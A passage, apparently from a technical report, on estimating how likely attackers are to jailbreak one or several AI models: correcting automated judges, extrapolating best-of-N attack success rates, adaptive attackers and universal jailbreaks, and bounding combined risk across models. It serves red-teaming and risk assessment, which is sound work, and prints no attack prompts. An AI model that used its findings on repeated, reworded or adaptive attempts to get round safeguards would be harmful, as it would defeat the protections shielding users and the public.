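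If three models all give harmful help on a goal, a judge that misses 23.6% of successes has only about a 1% chance of missing all three, but if only one model gives help, the chance of missing it is still 23.6%. Pooling models therefore offsets some of the judge's misses but multiplies its false alarms, so the combined figure tends to be too high when real successes are rare.

The judge's errors may not be independent. If the checklist for one goal is too loose, the judge may count harmless responses from many models as successful attacks on that goal. The false alarms will then be concentrated on fewer goals, but the judge's errors will make the models seem to share a weakness.

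The analyst should correct each model's rate before combining it with the others, using the judge's error rates for the same unit as the rate itself. Error rates for a single response don't apply to a rate based on the best of 50 responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate per response has a false positive rate of about 39.5% per goal when it grades 50 responses for each goal.

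When successes are rare, it is often simpler to have people read everything the judge flags. Twenty models with one response to each of 72 goals produce 1,440 responses, and a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 14 false alarms. A specialist could check the flagged responses in a day or so. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the successes that the judge missed, so the specialist also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged responses. Correcting for false alarms can change the results a great deal. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest one after the correction.

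### Deciding which rates to admit

The pool should contain only rates that answer the question in the estimate's definition. An analyst can put each published rate through six checks:

| Check | Admit the rate if | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The requests seek the harmful help in the definition and are equally hard for every model | Recalculate the rate on the relevant requests |
| Counting | The source states the unit, the number of attempts and whether one or all must succeed | Recalculate from the records of each attempt |
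| System | The version, settings and filters match what the attacker would face on the stated date | Retest the right version |
| Attacker | The red team's skill, time and use of conversation fit the stated attacker | Retest with the right effort |
| Choice of jailbreak | The team measured the rate on goals it had not used to choose the jailbreak | Test the jailbreak on new goals |
| Judge | The standard of success fits the definition, and people have measured the judge's errors on this model's responses | Judge the saved responses again and have people check a sample |

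Few published rates will pass all six. If the team kept the models' responses, the analyst can fix many failures without repeating the attacks, by applying one judge and one way of counting to every model's responses. Fixing problems with the system or the attacker usually requires a new test.

A rate that can't be made comparable may still serve as a minimum or maximum. If the goals, the attack and the judge are right, a single-attempt rate is a minimum for an attacker who can try many times, and so is a rate that counts a success only when every attempt succeeds. A test with the provider's filters switched off usually gives a maximum for the same attack on the full product.

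If the analyst cannot set even a limit, they should leave out the rate but keep the model. Suppose the published rate for D, the weakest of the four invented models, fails the checks, and the analyst can say only that D's p_i is between 5% and 60%. C's p_i is 10%, so the minimum chance of success on at least one model could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Deleting D would fix that minimum at 10%, which is right only if D is no easier to attack than C.

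## Extending a measured rate to many attempts

Rates that pass the comparability checks usually still come from small tests. A red team may have made ten or a hundred attempts at each goal, while an attacker with a script can make thousands. The analyst therefore needs ASR@N, the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, where N is the number of attempts the attacker can make.

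If every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. That gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a p of 1%, for example, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate.

### Goals that differ in difficulty

The formula is correct for one goal, but it gives wrong results when p is an average over many goals, which is what evaluators usually publish. For example, if each attempt has a 10% chance of success on one goal in ten and no chance on the others, the average is 1%.

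| Attempts per goal | Formula applied to the 1% average | True share of goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

By 100 attempts the attacker has almost certainly achieved every possible goal, so the other 900 attempts add almost nothing. Applying the formula to an average p can overestimate ASR@N but not underestimate it. Raising a goal's p from 0 to 1% adds far more to its chance of success over 100 attempts than raising it from 10% to 11%. For the same average p, the attacker can therefore expect to achieve fewer goals when a few easy ones account for the average than when p is the same for every goal.

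Estimating p separately for each goal, applying the formula to each and averaging the results leads to the opposite error. A goal with no successes in the test gets a p of zero, so it counts as impossible however many times the attacker tries. Suppose every goal really has a p of 0.5% and the red team makes 100 attempts at each. About 61% of the goals will show no success, so this method predicts that an attacker with 1,000 attempts at each will achieve about 39% of the goals, when the true figure is over 99%.

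On real models, many attacker goals have a small but non-zero chance of success per attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models without a jailbreak. For each request, they collected one response with randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on.

| Model | Requests answered with one response | Requests answered at least once in 10,000 |
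|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of those successes may be false alarms by the automated judge, which add up over 10,000 responses, but false alarms are unlikely to account for all of them. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Their strictest judge found at least one success on 50% of the requests, and an informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

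The table also suggests that some goals are close to impossible to achieve this way. Olmo 3 7B refused about four in five of the requests on all 10,000 attempts. A good forecast has to allow for attackers achieving some goals that they never achieved in the test, without assuming that they will soon achieve every goal.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

One way to extend a measured rate to many attempts is to estimate how the chance of success is distributed across all the goals, including those with no successes so far. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this for coding and mathematics problems as well as jailbreaks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into SABER, a method for red teams.

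SABER gives each goal its own chance of success per attempt, θ (theta), which stays the same from one attempt to the next. All N attempts at that goal fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so over the whole set of goals

1 − ASR@N = average of (1 − θ)^N

Calculating that average requires an assumption about how θ varies between goals. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and the average θ is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, which describes a list with many very hard goals. With this assumption the average has an exact value:

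1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, this simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the chance of failing at a single goal, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to goals with very small chances of success. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, so the remaining share depends more and more on the hard ones.

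To find α and β, the red team makes n attempts at each goal and records the number of successes, k. For any given α and β, the probability of seeing exactly k successes on a goal is

P(k) = (n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b) / Γ(a + b). Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial distribution. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the goals and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts pulls the curve towards small values of θ, but its own θ doesn't have to be zero.

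The analyst could now put α and β straight into the formula for ASR@N. Feng and colleagues usually got better forecasts by starting from the success rate that the red team had actually measured at n attempts. If the analyst writes the large-N formula once for n and once for N and divides one by the other, C cancels out:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

This is the anchored estimator. For example, if attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the estimated share of goals not yet achieved after 1,000 attempts is 40% × (100 / 1,000)^0.5, or about 13%. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore about 87%.

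The forecast depends heavily on α. All three rows below start from the same 60% at 100 attempts.

| α | Forecast ASR at 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | about 3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6,400 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 800 |

A larger α thus means faster growth. Feng and colleagues mistakenly write in one sentence that risk rises rapidly when α is small, and a reader who relied on it would rank attacks in the wrong order. Their data agree with the formula. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack with a fitted α of 0.37 had a lower single-attempt success rate than one with an α of 0.16, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the first attack had achieved 93% of the goals and the second 75%.

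### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals from the HarmBench benchmark. They ran three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the responses with two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per goal, enough to measure ASR@1000 directly. To imitate a small test, they then drew 100 of those attempts per goal at random and forecast ASR@1000 from those alone.

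The forecasts missed the measured figure by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline method, which treats goals without an observed success as impossible, missed by 12.04 points. It was too low in eleven of the twelve combinations and exact in the other, where the attack achieved every goal. In SABER's worst case, its forecast was 82.5% and the baseline's was 67.0%, while the measured figure was 88.6%.

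These results are good, though the test was fairly easy. In six of the twelve combinations the measured ASR@1000 was above 97%, so a forecast could be too high by less than 3 percentage points. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that its remaining errors tend to be underestimates, which are the worse kind of error in a safety estimate.

The Beta curve also didn't always fit: in Feng and colleagues' statistical tests, it passed in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They attribute this to an excess of goals that nearly always or almost never succeed, which a single Beta curve describes poorly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the spread of θ more flexibly, as a weighted mixture of several Beta curves. A mixture could describe a list with mostly very hard goals and a separate group of easy ones.

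A Beta curve doesn't include goals that are strictly impossible, so SABER's basic forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues give a variant for lists where a share π of the goals is unbreakable, for instance because a filter always catches them. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt will look unbreakable if all 100 attempts in a test fail, which has a 37% chance of happening.

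Feng and colleagues compared their forecasts with the same judge's verdicts after 1,000 attempts, so a small error means that they predicted those verdicts well. If some of the verdicts are false alarms, SABER treats them as real but rare successes and extrapolates from them. People should therefore check the successes on the hardest goals before the analyst fits anything, because a few false alarms there can change α a great deal.

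#### From a hundred attempts to ten thousand

SABER's main test extrapolated tenfold. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a hundredfold extrapolation by fitting several methods to the first 100 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and comparing their predictions with the results after 10,000 attempts. On two small Qwen models, SABER's Beta curve typically misestimated the share of requests still unanswered, by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli's own five-parameter method was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models.

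A twofold error in the forecast share of goals not yet achieved may matter little. If the true share is 2% and the forecast is 4%, the forecast ASR is 96% instead of 98%. The error matters more to someone worried about an attacker with one particular goal, if that goal is among the last to be achieved.

The cause of the errors is more worrying than their size. SABER assumes that α stays fixed, but the equivalent number in Biroli's data kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. If α rises with N, a forecast that holds it constant will tend to be too low, and the gap will widen the further the analyst extrapolates. Biroli also found that the number of goals on the list affects the curve. Once an attacker has achieved nearly all the goals on a list of 400, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one, which would be different on another list.

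The judge was again a source of error. A person who checked a sample of responses without seeing the judges' verdicts found that only 14% of the jailbreaks flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's method still extrapolated well with the stricter judge, but the level of risk was very different.

Fitting a straight line to the measured rates on a logarithmic chart is worse than either method. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the measured rates at 10, 50 and 100 attempts all come from the same responses, so they aren't independent, although an ordinary line fit assumes they are. In their tests, some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%.

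A red team that plans to extrapolate should spread its attempts over many goals. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals gave the most reliable estimate of α. When they used only 40 goals from the real list of 159, the average error grew from 1.7 points to 2.9. Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving extra attempts to the goals with the fewest successes, because the forecast for a large N depends mostly on the hard goals.

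### Forecasting the best of many requests

SABER suits an attacker who works through a fixed list of goals. Another attacker might have a single goal and thousands of ways to ask for it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, address this case in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They test far fewer requests and use the results to estimate how well the best of the thousands will work.

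Jones and colleagues start with the elicitation probability of each request, the chance that one response to it contains the harmful content. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a probability of at least one in a million (10^−6) and the top 0.1% have at least one in ten thousand (10^−4). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the requests become ten times rarer. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The top request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the top request in 100,000 should have an exponent of about 1.8, or a probability of about 1.7%.

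Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and they argue that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits here.

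They tested the extreme-value method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 would do. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. On average it was off by 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

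An error of a factor of 50 would make most estimates useless, but the probabilities in this test were tiny. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the model would write one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same help in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

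The best request is only part of what an attacker gains from trying many. If the attacker sends n different requests once each, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once, even when no single request works often. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

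Both calculations need good estimates of very small probabilities, which take many responses to measure directly. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance, a red team that takes 500 responses will usually see no successes. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, collect responses from the copy, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success.

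The weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The technique requires the model's weights, so outside red teams can't use it on a closed model, although the developer can. It also needs a judge to decide which responses are harmful.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the chance rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who varies the wording may therefore succeed far more often than one who repeats the same request, and a test that repeats one wording can miss most of the risk.

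They also used 30% of these rewordings to forecast the highest probability among the other 70%, and report that the forecasts were reliable. The forecasts extended to little more than twice as many requests, so this result is weaker evidence about large-scale attacks than the test by Jones and colleagues.

### Attackers who change their method

All these forecasts assume that the attacker draws each attempt independently from the same source. Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes jailbreaks that adapt to earlier responses. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step. A determined human attacker is likely to adapt and improve their attempts, which these methods don't account for.

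An attacker who learns from failed attempts can be much more likely to succeed than the measured rate suggests. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, but the attacker learns enough from the refusals to raise the chance to 5% for each of the next 50. A red team that stopped after 50 attempts and knew the 0.1% rate precisely would predict a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance is 93%. No curve fitted to the first 50 attempts could reveal the improvement, because it hadn't happened yet.

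Other departures from the assumption help the defender. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the provider permanently bans the attacker, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds before being banned only about 17% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without bans. Opening new accounts would restore some of that chance, but would take money or effort. Companies also change their safeguards, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a forecast for an attacker who works for half a year can't rely on one week's test.

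Attempts can also fail together. Someone who sends 1,000 slight variations of one idea may be repeating the same attempt, and a filter that catches one variation may catch them all. The effective number of attempts is then much smaller than 1,000. The analyst can check for this in the red team's records. If the success rate in the last hundred attempts differs clearly from the rate in the first hundred, or if successes come in runs, the simple formula doesn't apply.

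### Counting jailbreaks instead of responses

The independence assumption fails most seriously when one reusable jailbreak works on many goals. Suppose a model has 72 goals and a forecast ASR of 60% at the attacker's budget, and success means achieving at least 54 of the 72. If the outcomes for each goal are independent, the attacker achieves about 43 goals on average and has less than a 1% chance of reaching 54. But the same ASR could mean that the attacker has a 60% chance of finding one jailbreak that works on every goal and otherwise achieves none, which makes the chance of success 60%. ASR@N is the same in both cases, so it can't be used as p_i when success requires most of the goals.

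For that definition, it is better to count candidate jailbreaks, where a candidate succeeds if it works on at least 54 goals. The simple formula then applies to the number of candidates the attacker can develop and test. Of FAR.AI's random candidates, 6.3% were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By a rough calculation, an attacker who drew 20 candidates from the same source would have about a 73% chance of finding such a jailbreak for Grok and 30% for Gemini.

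A randomly chosen handmade candidate from FAR.AI had a 77% chance of being universal on Grok and a 46% chance on Gemini, so one expert candidate gave an attacker a better chance than 20 random ones. The analyst therefore has to match the candidates to the stated attacker before considering how many there are.

Suppose the attacker can develop 20 candidates in the 80 hours allowed, and a red team of similar skill has tried 400 independent candidates on each of the four invented models. On model D, 7 of the 400 were universal, a rate of 1.75% per candidate. The chance that at least one of the attacker's 20 candidates is universal is then 1 − 0.9825^20, or 30%. On model C, 2 of the 400 were universal, a rate of 0.5%, so the chance is about 10%.

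Model A's p_i of 1% corresponds to about one universal jailbreak in 2,000 candidates, and model B's p_i of 2% corresponds to about one in 1,000. A red team that tried 400 candidates on each model would probably find no universal jailbreak on either. The formula would then give zero for both, so the analyst has to use the highest rate that is still plausible after 400 failures.

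## Combining the rates of several models

Suppose the analyst has, for each reachable model i, the probability p_i that the attacker succeeds within budget, and for now treats these figures as exact. For the four invented models, they are 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. A second invented example has twenty models, each with a p_i of 5%. These probabilities limit the chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one model, but don't determine it exactly.

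### The lowest and highest possible answers

Picture 100 equally likely ways the attack could turn out. The attacker succeeds on D in 30 of these cases, on C in 10, on B in 2 and on A in 1. If every success on A, B or C falls within D's 30 cases, the attacker succeeds somewhere in only those 30. If no two successes ever share a case, the total is 30 + 10 + 2 + 1 = 43. In general,

largest p_i ≤ chance of success somewhere ≤ sum of all the p_i (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

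If an attacker succeeds on each of twenty models in five cases out of 100, the chance of succeeding on at least one model depends on how much those cases overlap. It is 5% if they are the same five cases for every model and 100% if they are a different five for each.

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, credits these limits to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) explain in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* that nobody can narrow the limits without more information, because each limit is reached exactly by some arrangement of the cases.

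The gap between the limits is at most the sum of the p_i of every model except the weakest, which is 13 percentage points for the four models and 95 for the twenty. Dependence, meaning how much success on one model raises or lowers the chance of success on another, therefore matters little when one model is far weaker than the rest. A government that would act on any risk above 25% needs no data on dependence for the four models, since D's rate alone exceeds that level, but it could decide almost nothing from the separate rates of the twenty similar models.

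### What independence would give

If the outcomes are independent, the formula for an attacker who sends several different requests to one model also works for several models:

chance of success somewhere = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one of the four models is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 38.9%. For the twenty models it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

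| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models (1%, 2%, 10%, 30%) | 30% | 38.9% | 43% |
| Twenty models (5% each) | 5% | 64% | 100% |

Treating an attacker's success on each model as independent is a strong assumption. The same attacker brings the same skill, and often the same jailbreak, to every model, and companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

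The formula has done badly on other kinds of AI failure. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested it on commercial services for recognising speech, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three speech services made mistakes on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, and a user who tried all three would get at least one right answer 97.3% of the time. All three actually failed on 12.9%, so the user would succeed 87.1% of the time. On all eleven datasets, the services all failed together and all succeeded together more often than they would under independence. These were ordinary errors, not jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs to succeed on only one model is in much the same position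 as a user who needs only one service to work.

### Why shared weaknesses lower one risk and raise another

For two models, the exact formula is

chance of success on C or D = p_C + p_D − chance of success on both

The subtraction is there because the sum counts every case of double success twice. Keeping C at 10% and D at 30%, the answer depends only on this overlap:

| Chance of success on both | Chance of success on at least one |
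|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 40% |
| 3% (independent) | 37% |
| 8% | 32% |
| 10% (every success on C is also one on D) | 30% |

With each model's success rate p_i fixed, positive dependence between successes lowers the chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one model. The average number of models on which the attacker succeeds is the sum of the p_i, whatever the dependence, so if successes cluster in some cases, there must be more cases with none.

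The bunching also makes success on many models at once more likely. Engineers usually worry about this effect, because a backup is useless if it fails whenever the main system does. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that when events are "associated", a strict form of positive dependence, the chance that at least one happens is no higher than under independence, and the chance that they all happen is no lower. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) likewise finds that wrongly assuming independence in a two-component system causes an error whose sign depends on whether the system needs both components or only one.

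A shared weakness is still bad. The comparison holds the p_i fixed, but discovering a jailbreak that works on every model raises all of them at once. An attacker with access to ten weak models is also harder to stop than an attacker with access to one, because after one company fixes its model, the other nine are still weak.

Li shows that the independence figure is not always a safe maximum, even when every pair of models is positively correlated. For example, three events could each have a 50% chance, with each pair happening together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. If all three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87.5%. Li constructs one arrangement with these single and paired chances where the chance of at least one is 73%, and another where it is 96%.

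### A shared factor behind twenty similar models

The twenty-model range of 5% to 100% is too wide to be useful, so the analyst has to assume something about how results on different models are related. A simple assumption is that a hidden factor, such as the attacker's skill on the day or the quality of their best jailbreak, makes some attacks easier than others on every model. Given that factor, an attack has the same chance θ of succeeding on each model, independently of the others. Across attacks, θ follows a Beta distribution.

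This is the Beta-binomial distribution that Feng and colleagues used for repeated attempts on one model, with models now in the place of attempts. The analyst can set its two parameters from the average rate p and the correlation ρ (rho) between any two models:

α = p × (1 − ρ) / ρ  and  β = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / ρ

ρ is 0 if two yes-or-no outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.2, α is 0.2 and β is 3.8. The resulting curve is very lopsided, with θ below 1% in more than half of all attacks but above 20% in about one in thirteen.

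The chance that all twenty models hold out is

(3.8 / 4) × (4.8 / 5) × (5.8 / 6) × … × (22.8 / 23) = 0.68

so the chance of success somewhere is about 32%, half the figure under independence. Each factor in the product has a meaning. The first model holds out with a probability of 95%. If it does, the attack is probably one of the weaker ones, so the second model's chance of holding out rises to 96%. By the twentieth model, after nineteen refusals, it has reached 99.1%.

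The same calculation for other correlations shows the two risks moving in opposite directions:

| Correlation between any two models | Success on at least one | Success on ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

In every row, the attacker succeeds on an average of exactly one model. Assuming independence gives inaccurate values in both columns, but the error is far larger in the second. Even a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in a small test, makes success on ten or more models about 30,000 times as likely as it would be under independence.

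The chance that the attacker succeeds on ten or more models (the second column) is at most 10% under any form of dependence, because the average number of successes is one. Salako gives the general formula for this limit, for "at least k out of n" events with unequal probabilities. For the four invented models, the formula gives a limit of 13% on the chance of success on two or more.

Converting the correlation ρ between N models into an effective number of independent models, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), can understate the chance that at least one attack succeeds. The effective number describes how much an average improves as more forecasters join. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI forecasters, where ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With twenty models and a correlation of 0.2,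 the effective number is about 4.2. Putting 4.2 into the independence formula gives a 19% chance of at least one success, well below the 32% from the shared-factor model.

### When another form of dependence fits better

In the Beta-binomial model, attacks range smoothly from weak to strong. Sometimes the dependence between AI models instead has a single identifiable cause, such as a filter that several companies buy from the same supplier. A common-cause model handles this case by including a small probability that the shared part fails and the attacker succeeds on every AI model that relies on it. Otherwise, attacks on the AI models succeed or fail independently.

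The choice of joint distribution matters even when the individual rates and pairwise correlations are fixed. Suppose that about 1.04% of the time one jailbreak works on all twenty models, and that the rest of the time each model independently has a 4% chance of being jailbroken. Every model still has a p_i of 5%, and the correlation between any two is still 0.2, but the chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one model is now 56%, compared with 32% under the Beta-binomial. The chance is higher because nearly all of the correlation comes from the rare shared jailbreak, and the rest of the time the attacker has twenty independent chances.

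A common-cause model is appropriate when several products depend on the same component. If five companies sell access to one model with the same safeguards, treating their products as a single model is simplest. The Beta-binomial fits better when the models are similar but separate and the quality of attacks varies gradually.

The Beta-binomial also gives every model the same average rate, so it can't describe A, B, C and D. Toups and colleagues use a simple model that can. They divide cases into two groups and multiply every service's failure rate by the same factor within each group. Applied to attacks, a fifth of them might be strong and have three times the usual success rate on every model, while the rest have half the usual rate:

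| | A | B | C | D | Success somewhere, if independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks (20%) | 3% | 6% | 30% | 90% | 93.6% |
| Other attacks (80%) | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 15% | 20.5% |
| All attacks | 1% | 2% | 10% | 30% | 35.1% |

The result is less than four percentage points below the independence figure of 38.9%, because D largely determines the result under any assumption. When Toups and colleagues fitted this kind of split to their data, the best fit usually put 20% or 30% of the cases in the hard group.

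A copula can also account for dependence between models, without dividing attacks into groups. In the most common version, each model gets a hidden score that is partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and the attacker succeeds on that model if the score passes its threshold. The analyst sets each threshold to reproduce the model's p_i, then adjusts the shared part to match the measured dependence. This method suits cases where the models have unequal rates and the attacks vary gradually.

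A copula can fit all the available data and still give the wrong answer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example with three components that each fail 40% of the time, where any two fail together 26.5% of the time. The standard copula puts the chance of at least one failure at 61%, but another arrangement with exactly the same single and paired rates makes it 67%. More data on those rates would narrow the margin of error around the copula's figure without correcting it. The paper therefore reports the copula's result as a diagnostic and never as a guarantee.

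### Narrowing the range with measured overlaps

Measuring how often an attacker succeeds on several models together is better than assuming a form of dependence. Suppose the red team tested C and D together and found that the attacker succeeds on both 8% of the time. The chance of success on C or D is then exactly 10% + 30% − 8% = 32%, which is the new lower limit on the chance of success on at least one of the four models. A and B can add at most 1 and 2 percentage points, so the upper limit is 35%. This measurement cuts the range from 13 points to 3 and rules out the 38.9% calculated by assuming independence.

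Yang and colleagues describe the general versions of both limits. For the lower limit, the analyst picks any group of models, adds up their p_i and subtracts the overlap of every pair in the group. Every group gives a valid lower limit, and the best is the highest, called the Kounias bound. In the four-model example, it comes from the group of C and D.

The upper limit, known as the Hunter bound, is the sum of all the p_i minus the overlaps for a chosen set of model pairs. If the models are dots and the chosen pairs are lines between them, the lines must connect all the dots without forming a loop, which takes one line fewer than there are dots. The best choice has the largest total overlap, because it gives the lowest limit. Unmeasured overlaps count as zero, which keeps the limit valid.

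Li points out that with three or more models, subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum of the rates gives a lower limit on the chance that the attacker succeeds on at least one model. People have mistakenly used it as an upper limit. If three models each have a p_i of 10% and the attacker always succeeds or fails on all of them together, the true chance of success on at least one is 10%. The rates add up to 30%, and so do the three overlaps, so subtracting all the overlaps gives zero. The Hunter bound subtracts only two of them and gives 10%.

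The analyst should use the overlap rather than a correlation in these formulas, as Li recommends, because a correlation is hard to interpret when the models' rates differ. The correlation between C and D can't exceed about 0.51, even if every attack that works on C also works on D. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore mean that nearly every attack that works on C also works on D, though a reader might take it to mean that the two models are only moderately alike.

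With many similar models, the chance that an attacker succeeds on at least one can vary widely even when the correlation between every pair is known exactly. If the correlation between any two of the twenty models were exactly 0.2, that chance could be anywhere from 18% to 77%. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) show in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* how high the chance can be if every pair is independent. For the twenty models, the maximum is about 95%, reached when the attacker succeeds on exactly one model 95% of the time and on all twenty 0.25% of the time. They also prove that knowing all pairs are independent can lower the simple upper limit by at most a quarter.

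Measuring overlaps among three or more models narrows the range further. A linear programme, a standard optimisation method, can search every pattern of success and failure that fits the measurements and find the lowest and highest possible answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this method to bound the chance that all four AI agents in a chain succeed. Adding the three-way overlaps to the single and paired rates narrowed the range by 85.7%. Four models have only 16 possible patterns, but twenty have more than a million, and no red team could measure all the overlaps among them.

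If the red team ran the same attacks on every model, the analyst can count the attacks that succeeded on at least one model instead of using these formulas. Li compared the two approaches on a two-step system for classifying network attacks. With enough test cases, a direct count of the combined failures gave an upper limit 13.7% tighter than the simple sum, while a limit calculated from separately measured rates and overlaps was only 0.6% tighter on average.

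### Combining goal by goal

When success means getting one particular request answered, much of the dependence between models arises because some requests are easy on every model and others hard on every model. The analyst can account for this by applying the independence formula to each request separately and then averaging the results.

Suppose three models each have a 90% chance of answering the same two goals out of ten and a 5% chance of answering the other eight. The attacker's chance of getting an answer from at least one model is 99.9% on each of the two easy goals and 14.3% on each of the eight hard ones, for an average of 31%. Combining the models' average rates, which are 22% each, gives 1 − 0.78^3, or 53%, which is too high.

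Averaging each model's rate over the goals before combining the models can also give too low a figure. If there are three models and three goals, and each model has a 90% chance of answering a different goal and no chance on the other two, then every model averages 30%. Combining these averages gives 66%, but the attacker's real chance on each goal is 90%.

| | Average first, then combine | Combine each goal, then average |
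|---|---|---|
| Three models weak on the same goals | 53% | 31% |
| Three models weak on different goals | 66% | 90% |

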